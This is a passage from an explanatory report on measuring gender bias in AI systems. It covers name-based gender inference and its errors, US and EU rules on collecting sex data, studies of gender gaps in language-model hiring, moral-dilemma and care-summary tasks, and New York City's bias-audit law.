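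LLMs have the same difficulty. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, gave 10,000 romanised Chinese names, chosen to include many ambiguous ones, to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It answered "Unknown" for 91.8% of them. It chose the more common gender for 85.1% of the rest, compared with 70.4% for Genderize.io, which labelled far more names. The two did equally well on the names that both labelled.

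Photographs can help where names are uninformative. *Inferring Gender from Names on the Web* (2016) found that face-analysis software was much more accurate than name tools for South Koreans. But such software also makes errors, and *Reflections on Gender Analyses of Bibliographic Corpora* warns that adding it could introduce bias, particularly against darker-skinned women. Human judges are also unreliable at identifying non-binary people. In *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), people judging by appearance recognised 3 of the 15 computer scientists who had described themselves as non-binary. The full procedure got all 15 wrong because it used names first.

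### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a hiring tool selects 45% of 1,000 men and 35% of 1,000 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. The auditor guesses gender from names and mislabels 10% of each group, so the people labelled "women" are 900 women and 100 men.

| Label | Women selected | Men selected | Total selected | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Women" (900 women, 100 men) | 315 | 45 | 360 | 36% |
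| "Men" (900 men, 100 women) | 35 | 405 | 440 | 44% |

The measured gap is 8 points. The impact ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.82, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. In general, if errors are unrelated to selection:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of people labelled "women" who are men, and b is the share of people labelled "men" who are women. If there are equal numbers of women and men, the error rates for Chinese authors in the table above make a 19% and b 33%. A true gap of 10 points would then appear as 4.8 points. An audit that relied on Genderize.io could miss about half the bias against Chinese women while reporting most of the bias against European women.

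An auditor who knows the error rates a and b can reverse the calculation: 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10. But the auditor has to measure those rates among the applicants themselves, for example by asking a random sample of them their gender. The average for social scientists would be useless in Singapore, where Genderize.io mislabelled or failed to label half of the runners in Sebo and colleagues' study.

Errors in gender labels can make a gap look larger if they are related to selection. For example, a biased tool that reads first names might select 45% of people with male-sounding names and 35% of people with female-sounding ones. If 10% of each sex have a name that suggests the other, the tool selects 44% of men and 36% of women. The true gap is 8 points, but an auditor who labels people by name will measure 10. Lockhart and colleagues accept name-based guesses in studies of perceived gender. Such labels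 are right for measuring how the tool responds to names, but wrong for counting how many women lost a place.

Missing labels can also distort a comparison. Pipal and colleagues tested this with race, using North Carolina voters who had stated their race. The white voters were on average 4.3 years older than the Black voters, but Claude Haiku's labels overstated the difference by 6.0 years, mainly because the model tended to return "Unknown" for older Black voters. On party registration, every tool's labels understated the gap between Black and white voters, by 36% to 65%. A statistical method that combined probabilities of race with the outcome came close to the true gap, but Pipal and colleagues say no validated equivalent exists for gender.

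### What American lenders may ask

Federal law bans sex discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements the ban, generally forbids lenders from asking an applicant's sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rule and lists the exceptions in *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. A form may offer a choice of title, such as Ms or Mr, if it says the choice is optional. The ban on asking makes it harder for a loan officer to discriminate, but it also means that a credit card company can't simply compare its approval rates for women and men.

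Mortgage lenders, by contrast, must ask the sex of anyone who applies to buy or refinance their main home, under the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*. The applicant may refuse to answer, in which case the lender must record their sex from their appearance or surname, if possible. This won't help much with online applications, because the lender can't see the applicant and an English surname hardly ever reveals sex.

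From 1 January 2028, lenders that make at least 1,000 small-business loans a year will have to ask the sex of a business's main owners, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues Final Section 1071 Rule* (2026). The form will offer only "male" and "female", and owners may decline to answer. The people who decide on the loan generally won't be allowed to see the answers. But lenders won't have to report prices or reasons for refusal, so the data will be poor evidence of whether women pay more for the same loan.

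Any lender may also ask about sex for a "self-test" of its own compliance, as long as it tells applicants that the answer is optional. If the lender corrects any discrimination it finds, the results are privileged and nobody can use them against it. But the Federal Reserve (1997) explained that the privilege covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending in fictitious applicants or surveying real ones, and not statistical analysis of existing loan files. If a lender guesses its customers' gender from those files and finds a gap, that finding may therefore be used as evidence against it.

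Lenders now have less reason to test for gender disparities, because in April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*) to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability.

### What European law allows

European companies face fewer obstacles to recording sex than many of them may assume. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and gender are not on the list. An employer that wants to compare selection rates for women and men therefore doesn't need an Article 9 exception, but it must still follow the GDPR's ordinary rules, such as having a lawful reason and collecting no more data than it needs.

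It will need one for some related questions. Testing whether a tool disadvantages Black women requires data on ethnicity, and testing whether it disadvantages pregnant women requires data on health.

Bias against transgender people is the hardest to test. Records of medical transition are health data. It is less clear whether the fact that someone is transgender belongs to a special category, but a cautious company would treat it as if it did. The usual male-or-female field doesn't help, because it doesn't distinguish a transgender woman recorded as female from any other woman. A company can therefore audit lawfully and accurately for bias against women and still miss bias against transgender women.

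The new Article 4a of the EU AI Act, set out in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), provides an exception for bias testing. It lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data when strictly necessary to meet their duties to detect and correct bias. The same permission extends to employers and others that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, including chatbots. These others may use it only if the possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

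The safeguards are the same for everyone. A company must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective
- limit re-use of the data and protect it with up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes
- restrict access to authorised people and document it
- keep the data from other parties
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner
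- record why it needed the data

The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary". The National Law Review reported that EU privacy regulators objected in January 2026. Cuatrecasas notes that the Parliament and the Council both insisted on "strictly necessary".

An employer could give an outside auditor its applicants' sex under the ordinary rules, but the ban on sharing data with other parties might prevent it from sharing their ethnicity. An auditor who works on the employer's own computers and under its instructions might not count as another party, though Article 4a doesn't settle this. The ban could discourage independent audits of the groups whose treatment is hardest to see.

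### Gender and ethnicity together

Splitting the results by gender alone can hide a large bias. Suppose a tool selects 45% of men, 45% of 900 white women and 25% of 100 Black women. It selects 43% of women overall, only 2 points below the rate for men, although the rate for Black women is 20 points below it.

Splitting by ethnicity as well as gender reveals the problem, but the groups soon become tiny. According to census figures given by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 1,000 applicants who matched New York City's population would include about 158 white women, 110 Black women and 82 Asian women, but only 18 women of two or more races and one American Indian or Alaska Native woman. If the tool selected 6 of the 18, their selection rate would be 33%, and one more selection would raise it to 39%. Transgender applicants would be about as scarce. Lockhart and colleagues' survey of almost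 20,000 people included 97 transgender people.

New York's bias-audit law lets auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to end this exclusion because it removes some of the people the law is supposed to protect. They are right that audits shouldn't omit small groups, but the selection rate for a group of one woman can only be 0% or 100%. Publishing the counts and combining data from several employers that use the same tool would be more useful.

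Combining several years of data would also make the groups larger, but Galdon Clavell and González Sendino recommend, with good reason, using only the last 12 months.

### Why a result goes out of date

A system's results can change when its applicants change, even if nobody touches the code, so a correct audit from last year may not describe this year's results. Under the career-gap rule, 70 of 100 women and 90 of 100 men passed, an impact ratio of 0.78. If the employer then advertises to parents returning to work, and 50 of the next 100 women have a long gap, only 50 will pass. If the men's rate stays the same, the impact ratio falls to 0.56.

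Systems built on LLMs can also change when the supplier replaces the model or the employer edits the prompt. Models can be sensitive to such edits. When Pipal and colleagues added each voter's county to their request, the share of voters Claude Haiku labelled fell from 53.8% to 31.1%, even though it had more information. With one alternative wording, it refused to label 99% of names.

If the auditor also uses an LLM to label gender, a new version of that LLM can change the measured gap even when the audited system has not changed. Pipal and colleagues therefore also ran a fixed copy of an open model on their own machine, and a second run produced all the same labels. An auditor should do something similar, and should repeat the audit after any substantial change to the model, the prompt or the applicants, because auditing only on a fixed annual date could leave a new model untested for months.

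### The privacy objection

The labels that help an auditor could also help someone who wants to discriminate. A data breach could expose a person's ethnicity or reveal that they are transgender, and a company that collects such data for testing may be tempted to use it for marketing. Auditors who guess people's gender don't have to ask for it, but wrong guesses can also do harm. Lockhart and colleagues cite evidence that people find it more harmful when an algorithm gets their gender wrong than when a person does. They recommend that researchers sometimes refuse to infer gender.

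These are strong reasons to keep the data from the people who make decisions, but weaker reasons to collect none, because without it the applicants whom a biased system rejects couldn't prove the bias. The American small-business lending rule is a sensible model, in which the lender collects the answers but the loan officer can't see them.

Applicants could tell their gender to a trusted, independent third party. The employer would send that body its decisions under code numbers and get back only the selection rates for women and men. Article 4a would complicate this for ethnicity or health, but not for sex.

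Publishing only totals protects most people, but not people in the smallest groups. If a report shows that the tool rejected the only American Indian woman who applied, her colleagues may know who she is. The publisher would have to merge her group with another or withhold the figure.

Randomised response can protect individuals by adding noise to their answers before anyone collects them. Each applicant's device changes "woman" to "man", or the reverse, with a known probability. If that probability is 10%, a gap of 10 points appears as 8, as it did with the faulty name tool, but here the auditor knows the error rate exactly and can correct the result by dividing by 0.8. A 10% chance gives little privacy, however, since most recorded answers are still true. With a 25% chance, a 10-point gap would appear as 5, and the auditor would need roughly four times as many applicants as with unaltered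 answers to measure it with the same precision. A large bank could have enough applicants to compare women and men this way, but a group of 18 women of two or more races would be too small for any auditor to measure.

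## Which gender do current models favour, and by how much?

Current models don't favour the same gender in every task. Bolzoni and Capraro tested ten models from nine vendors between May and July 2026 and found gaps in both directions. Two of the models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, leaned towards boys in one task and were more protective of women in the other.

### Who wrote this phrase?

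In the first task, the researchers gave each model 40 short phrases written as if by a child and asked it to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. Seventeen phrases fitted a stereotype about girls, such as liking pink, and 17 fitted a stereotype about boys, such as liking blue. The other six stated the writer's gender, as a check. Each model responded to each phrase ten times.

An "inclusivity index" measures how far the answers depart from the stereotype. A girl counts as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary writer as 0.5:

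inclusivity of a phrase = average of |stereotyped answer − model's answer|

Suppose a model attributes a phrase about a doll to a girl seven times, a boy twice and a non-binary child once. Each girl counts as 0 because she matches the stereotype, each boy counts as 1, and the non-binary child counts as 0.5, so the index is (7 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.25. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 0, and one that always contradicts it scores 1.

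Bolzoni and Capraro then compared each model's average for feminine phrases with its average for masculine ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 gave masculine phrases to girls more readily than they gave feminine phrases to boys. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the reverse. The other five models showed no significant gap.

The two averages also give the overall share of girls among a model's imagined writers. If each non-binary writer counts as half a girl, that share is (1 − feminine index + masculine index) ÷ 2, which is 62% for Mistral Small 4 and 38% for Qwen3.6.

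Microsoft Copilot's gap of 0.025 was not significant, but with so few phrases the true gap could plausibly be as large as 0.2 in either direction, about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.6's significant gap. Sonnet 4.6's gap was no longer significant when the six check phrases were excluded. A model can also have equal averages and still stereotype. Claude Fable 5 scored about 0.12 on both kinds of phrase, so it gave the expected answer nearly nine times in ten.

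### Whom may one harm to prevent a catastrophe?

The second task, the nuclear-apocalypse dilemma described earlier, covered torture as well as abuse. A rating of 7 means strong agreement that the act is acceptable.

| Model | Index, feminine phrases | Index, masculine phrases | Abuse of a woman / a man | Torture of a woman / a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.158 | 0.198 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
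| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.075 | 0.085 | 5.32 / 7.00 | 6.94 / 6.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.275 | 1.48 / 7.00 | 7.00 / 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 | 4.87 / 7.00 | 6.74 / 7.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 | 4.12 / 4.78 | 4.84 / 6.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 | 1.04 / 6.10 | 1.22 / 5.44 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.160 | 0.135 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.315 | 0.038 | 7.00 / 7.00 | 7.00 / 7.00 |
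| Qwen3.6 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 1.00 / 7.00 | 5.08 / 6.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.115 | 0.120 | 4.79 / 5.06 | 5.00 / 5.10 |

Six models rated the abuse of a man as significantly more acceptable than the abuse of a woman, and a seventh, Mistral Small 4, had a significant gap only for torture. The remaining three never varied their answers. Llama 4 Scout and Copilot rejected every act, while DeepSeek V4-Flash strongly agreed with every one. DeepSeek is therefore perfectly unbiased by this measure, so a model can score well on it and still have poor judgement.

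Gemini and Claude Fable 5 sometimes refused to answer, but only when the victim was a woman. Claude Fable 5 refused 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman. The published averages exclude refusals, which puts Claude Fable 5's gap at 0.27 points. If each refusal counted as a rating of 1, the gap would be about 1.5 points.

The models may have picked up a human intuition. Bolzoni and Capraro cite a 2016 study in which people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. But the 50 answers are repeats of one English sentence, so they show that GPT-5.5 reliably answers that sentence differently for women and men, not that it would give less weight to men's safety in other situations. Several models also favoured women in a setting closer to real decisions. Lam and Mesch (2026), which Bolzoni and Capraro also cite, found that these models recommended more lenient treatment for women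 who had abused a partner than for men who had, though not for other offences.

### Whom would a model hire?

Hiring studies are closer to what mandates cover, but their results also conflict. An influential early study, by Wilson and Caliskan (2024), found a preference for men in three models that match résumés to job adverts by comparing their embeddings. According to the summary in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), the models favoured women's names in 11.1% of comparisons. Some of the other comparisons were ties, and the figure is not the share of women selected.

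A later study also found a preference for men, this time in LLMs that generate text. The Techstrong article *Are Open Source Hiring Bots Biased Toward Men?* describes how Sugat Chaturvedi and a colleague tested six mid-sized open models on 332,044 Indian job adverts. When the models had to choose between an equally qualified woman and man, they chose the woman significantly less often, especially for better-paid jobs.

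*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) found the opposite with a similar question. Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, and asked which candidate was better. He then swapped the names and asked again. Over about 30,000 decisions in 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model had a significant preference for women. When he replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced which label each gender received, the preference disappeared.

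Models show a smaller gap when asked about one applicant at a time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used 48,048 pairs of applicants with identical records for real entry-level jobs in the United States, and asked 13 models whether to offer each person a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two had no significant gap.

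In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) had seven older models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, act as hiring managers. They gave the models 120 real résumés and asked separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Overall, the models hired women 14.46% more often than men with identical résumés and rated them as more qualified, but most offered women less money.

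Keita and colleagues found a pay gap in the same direction. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, for each of six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Each model did this in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

| Study | Question | Who did better | Size of gap |
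|---|---|---|---|
| Chaturvedi and colleague | Which of two candidates? | Men | Larger in better-paid jobs |
| Rozado | Which of two candidates? | Women | 56.9% against 43.1% |
| Rozado | Score one CV from 1 to 10 | Women | Negligible |
| Gao and colleagues | Interview this person? | Men in 1 model, women in 10, neither in 2 | 1.92 points for men to 5.80 for women |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Hire this person? | Women | 14.46% more often |
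| Gerszberg and colleagues | What pay? | Men, in most models | Under 3 cents per dollar overall |
| Keita and colleagues | What salary? | Men | 0.98% to 2.82% |

### Why do the hiring studies disagree?

GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points when Gao and colleagues asked it whom to interview. But when Keita and colleagues had it act as an ordinary recruiter, it estimated pay $899 a year higher for the male version of a résumé. A vendor could cite the first study as evidence that the model doesn't hold women back, while a rejected man could cite the same study as evidence that it disadvantages men.

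The wording of the résumé matters too. Keita and colleagues' male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in their descriptions as well as the name. For example, one man was a "technical lead", while his female counterpart was a "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they varied the name line (name, title and pronouns) and the descriptions separately. The masculine descriptions raised the estimate in every case. A male name line raised it in three of four models when they acted as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as the senior expert. For GPT-4o-mini, the male name line had no significant effect in either role.

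Much of GPT-4o-mini's pay gap therefore seems to come from the descriptions, and a test that swapped only names would miss that part. It would still affect real applicants if women and men tend to describe themselves in these ways. That would look more like disparate impact than disparate treatment.

Job adverts can have a similar effect. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which adverts in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT reproduced this gendered framing when assessing candidates. This could help explain why studies using different adverts disagree, though nobody has run the Indian and American adverts through the same models with the same prompt.

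The order of the candidates can matter more than their gender. The models Rozado tested chose the first CV 63.5% of the time, so the advantage of being listed first was about twice that of having a woman's name. He cancelled out this effect by showing each pair in both orders, but an employer who lists applicants alphabetically would leave it in place. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a preregistered audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and order effects were comparable in size to the demographic differences it set out to measure.

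The gap can also differ between versions of a model. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, it went from 1.92 points in favour of men in GPT-3.5 to 1.85 in favour of women in GPT-4o-mini. In GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, it was 0.11 points in favour of men, which is not significant.

A gap between women's and men's ratings doesn't show which group the model treats unusually. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to identical ones without names. One Gemini model rated both women and men lower than the nameless résumés for one job, a Claude model rated both higher for another, and a DeepSeek model rated only the women higher. Comparing only women with men would have missed much of this.

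### Stories, quarrels and other everyday tasks

Pikuliak (2025) ran 12 models through the 14 tests in *GenderBench*, which helps show where gender matters most. He rated each result as healthy, cautionary, critical or catastrophic, using thresholds he admits are subjective. He also converted the results to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse.

Most of the decision tests showed little sign of gender bias. In a test of hiring emails, the gap in acceptance rates was between 0.00 and 0.03 for all 12 models. Accuracy on medical questions about women and men differed by at most 0.02.

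In quarrels, by contrast, the models often took the woman's side, with scores from 0.13 to 0.63. Pikuliak described a dispute between a man and a woman, such as one about laundry, asked the models who was right, then reversed the roles. The models also wrote more female characters than male ones, and tended to give male characters stereotypically male jobs or traits.

Pikuliak found that models from different companies behaved much alike, whereas Bolzoni and Capraro found sharp differences a year later. The two studies used different tests, so this isn't good evidence that the models have diverged, though they may have. Pikuliak also suspects that researchers adjust their experiments until they find bias and publish less about tests that models pass. If so, the literature will make gender bias look more common than it is, and his own favourable results are a useful correction.

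### Whose care needs get written down?

Some English councils use LLMs to summarise social workers' notes, and a summary that plays down someone's needs could lead to them receiving less care. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used a London council's notes on 617 older people and made a second version of each with the gender reversed. Four models summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

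Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure, but Google's Gemma did. Its summaries of men were more negative and used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*. In an example from Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, its summary suggested that she was "independent".

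Councils allocate care according to need, so the gloomier summary could be more useful to have, even though a test of tone alone would show Gemma to be biased against men. Rickman didn't test whether social workers would give the woman less care, and it would be worth showing them both versions to find out.

The result for Llama 3 needs some caution, because Rickman also used that model to tidy the notes and reverse the genders. Llama 3 may have summarised the notes more consistently because they contained its own phrasing. The Gemma he tested was a small model from 2024, and Google replied that Gemma had reached its third generation. Rickman says in LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* that his research highlights problems with one model, but that councils and others are deploying more models all the time.

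Adapting a model to medicine doesn't necessarily reduce gender bias. When Ngo and colleagues had models guess patients' gender, the three medical models were biased in the same direction as the general models they came from, and slightly more strongly.

### Which gaps would change a decision?

The impact ratio allows a rough comparison of the hiring results. In Rozado's forced choices, it is 43.1 ÷ 56.9 = 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. Of the 13 models Gao and colleagues tested, only Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, would fail, with a ratio of about 0.79. The other 12 had ratios above 0.95.

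A forced choice can turn a tiny preference into a large gap. Suppose a model scores two matched CVs at 8.0 and adds 0.1 for a woman's name. An employer that interviews everyone above 7 will treat the two alike, but one that asks for the single best candidate will always get the woman. Rozado's data fit this pattern. When the models he tested scored CVs one at a time, women averaged only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model had a significant gap.

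A model can have a very small average gap and still make decisions that depend on the name. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was nearly zero, yet it gave the man and the woman different answers in 3,422 of the 48,048 pairs, or 7%. It favoured the man in 1,738 of these and the woman in 1,684. Some of the differences may be random, since hosted models can answer identical requests differently even at settings meant to prevent it. If they aren't random, thousands of people would have a grievance that doesn't show up in the average.

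The pay gaps are small in percentage terms but would be noticeable to the person affected. On a salary of $80,000, a gap of 0.98% to 2.82% is roughly $800 to $2,300 a year, if the employer follows the model's estimate. For comparison, Keita and colleagues note that the EU's pay transparency rules require employers to carry out a joint pay assessment when an unexplained gap reaches 5%.

### Overcorrection or an artificial test?

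Some researchers suspect that models favour women because developers overcorrected for bias against them. If human raters penalise answers that look sexist, training could push a model past equal treatment. Gao and colleagues prefer this kind of explanation. The only 2023 model they tested favoured men, and most later ones favoured women. The models that favoured women also tended to favour Black applicants, as expected if the same training caused both. Gerszberg and colleagues also suggest that models may overcompensate when a question risks a biased answer. This could explain why the results for hiring and pay differ, if "Do you hire this candidate?" looks more like a test of discrimination than a request for a salary does.

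But the evidence for a change over time comes from a single old model, and the models Gerszberg and colleagues studied, from about the same period, already favoured women overall. Outsiders can't inspect the training, and Rozado and Pikuliak both leave open which stage of it produces the preference.

The other explanation is that the preference is mostly a product of artificial tests and would rarely matter in practice. Real applicants differ in experience and skill, so a model would seldom need to use gender to break a tie. The small gaps in single-CV scores and in Pikuliak's hiring tests support this. So do the gaps for the four newest models in Gao and colleagues' gender test, which ranged from 0.67 points in favour of women to 0.11 in favour of men.

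There are two good objections to this. Rozado points out that finalists for a job are often closely matched, and a forced choice is realistic in that case. Realistic context can also increase the gap. Keita and colleagues report that when Karvonen and Marks (2025) added such context to hiring prompts, interview rates favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

*JobFair* (2024) found significant gender gaps in seven of ten models. It distinguishes "statistical" bias, where a model uses gender to guess at missing information, from "taste-based" bias, which remains however much the model knows about the applicant. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the gaps in *JobFair* barely changed when the researchers altered the résumés' content. This suggests that extra detail about real applicants wouldn't remove the preference by itself.

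The overcorrection and artificial-test explanations may well both be true. Overcorrection would explain why the models lean towards women, and the forced choice would explain why Rozado's gap is so much larger than most of the others.

### What can a regulator infer from one study?

If a man complained to a regulator about a screening tool built on GPT-4o-mini, Gao and colleagues' results would be a good reason to investigate, because the model favoured women when applicants' records were identical. The results wouldn't show that the tool did the same, since the vendor may use a different prompt, hide names or ask for a score instead of a yes or no. Similarly, audits of other companies' models can't settle the class-action claims in a lawsuit against Workday, whose screening software allegedly discriminated against women, among others. A federal judge in California allowed those claims to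 proceed in June 2026.

A finding of no bias has the same limits. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini runs from 0.14 points in favour of women to 0.35 in favour of men, which is strong evidence against a large average gap in that test. But the test covered only entry-level American jobs and one-word answers, with the model's reasoning switched off, so a regulator couldn't rely on it for executive pay in Germany. Rozado notes that some companies advertise "bias-free evaluations". No study of this kind could support such a claim, because a different prompt might still reveal a bias.

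Averages also leave out how much results vary from one job to another. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two systems that both have an average impact ratio of 0.85. The one with more variable results is over 60% more likely to fall below 0.80 on a given occasion. In the research on hiring-tool fairness that the paper reviews, 75% of the results came without any estimate of variability, so a regulator reading those studies couldn't tell which system was riskier.

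The age of the hiring studies is also a problem. None of them tested for gender bias in any of the ten models that Bolzoni and Capraro examined, and three used GPT-3.5, which has since been retired. A regulator assessing a hiring tool built on GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5 would have evidence from tests involving dolls and nuclear apocalypses, but none from these studies about hiring, and would have to order a new test.

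## What happened when New York City required bias audits?

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must have them audited every year and publish the results. Researchers checked a group of employers in late 2023 and found that few had published anything, but it's impossible to tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

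### Which tools the law covers

The detailed rules, set out in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), cover tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. They apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a recruiter's judgement. They cover early screening as well as the final choice.

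The law therefore doesn't cover a recruiter who treats a tool's score as one of several equally important factors, even if it covers another firm that uses the same tool. According to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law also doesn't apply to software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply. For the law to apply, the job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job associated with a city office.

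The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped develop or use the tool, and anyone who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer is responsible if no audit is done.

### From raw counts to a published ratio

The rule includes a worked example, in which an auditor examines a résumé-screening tool using data from several employers.

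| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 667 ÷ 1,390 = 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 555 ÷ 1,181 = 47.0% | 47.0 ÷ 48.0 = 0.979 |

The auditor then does the same for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations of those categories with sex. The gaps are larger among the combinations. The tool selected 52.2% of white men and 42.0% of Black men, a ratio of 0.81.

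The lowest ratio in the example, 0.79, is for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because these women make up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out their ratio, and every remaining ratio would then be above 0.80. But the summary must still give the group's number of applicants, its selection rate and the reason for the exclusion, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

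Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median for all applicants. In the rule's example, a tool scores applicants on "culture fit", and 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82.

This method can miss a large bias among the top scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio would be 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and 4 women, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate. An auditor may report this disparity too, but the rule doesn't require it.

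### Missing people and borrowed data

The résumé-screening example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, because auditors are not allowed to infer either from names or other information. If all 250 were women and the tool had rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 38.8% and their impact ratio 0.81. If the tool had selected them, the women's rate would be 56.3%, and men would be the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.85. The published ratio of 0.979 could therefore hide a noticeable gap in either direction. The employer must, however, publish the number of people left out.

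Pooling can have a bigger effect. The rule lets an employer rely on an audit that combines data from several users of the same tool, as long as it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose a small firm and a large one pool their results:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Large firm | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
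| Pooled | 480 of 1,000 | 510 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

The small firm selects women at half the rate of men, but it can lawfully publish a pooled ratio of 0.94. Pooling can also create a gap that no single employer has, as combining the warehouse and office jobs did earlier. The department doesn't require the pooled employers to have used the tool for the same kind of job.

Allowing pooling makes sense because it may be the only way to learn anything about small groups. The problem is that employers don't have to publish their own counts next to the pooled ones.

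An auditor may use test data if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit. The department has not defined statistical significance or set any requirements for test data, although the summary must explain where the data came from.

### What an employer must do with a bad result

An employer must publish its audit results. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and, according to the department's guidance, doesn't require any specific action based on the results. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles those complaints.

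The summary must appear on the employment section of the employer's website and stay there for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The notice must state which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses and how to request an alternative process. Employers don't have to offer an alternative, so many applicants can avoid the tool only by not applying.

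Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers from Cornell University and elsewhere had 155 students look for the audits. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a keen job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about any audits the search had missed.

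| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents, but the study doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit may not use a hiring tool at all, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may use a covered tool but not have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent its notices by email, posted its audit somewhere the students didn't look, or chosen not to publish the result of its audit. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to.

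Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some were probably right. The sample was also mostly firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the students searched only four months after enforcement began, so the figures may not hold for shops and warehouses, or for the city today.

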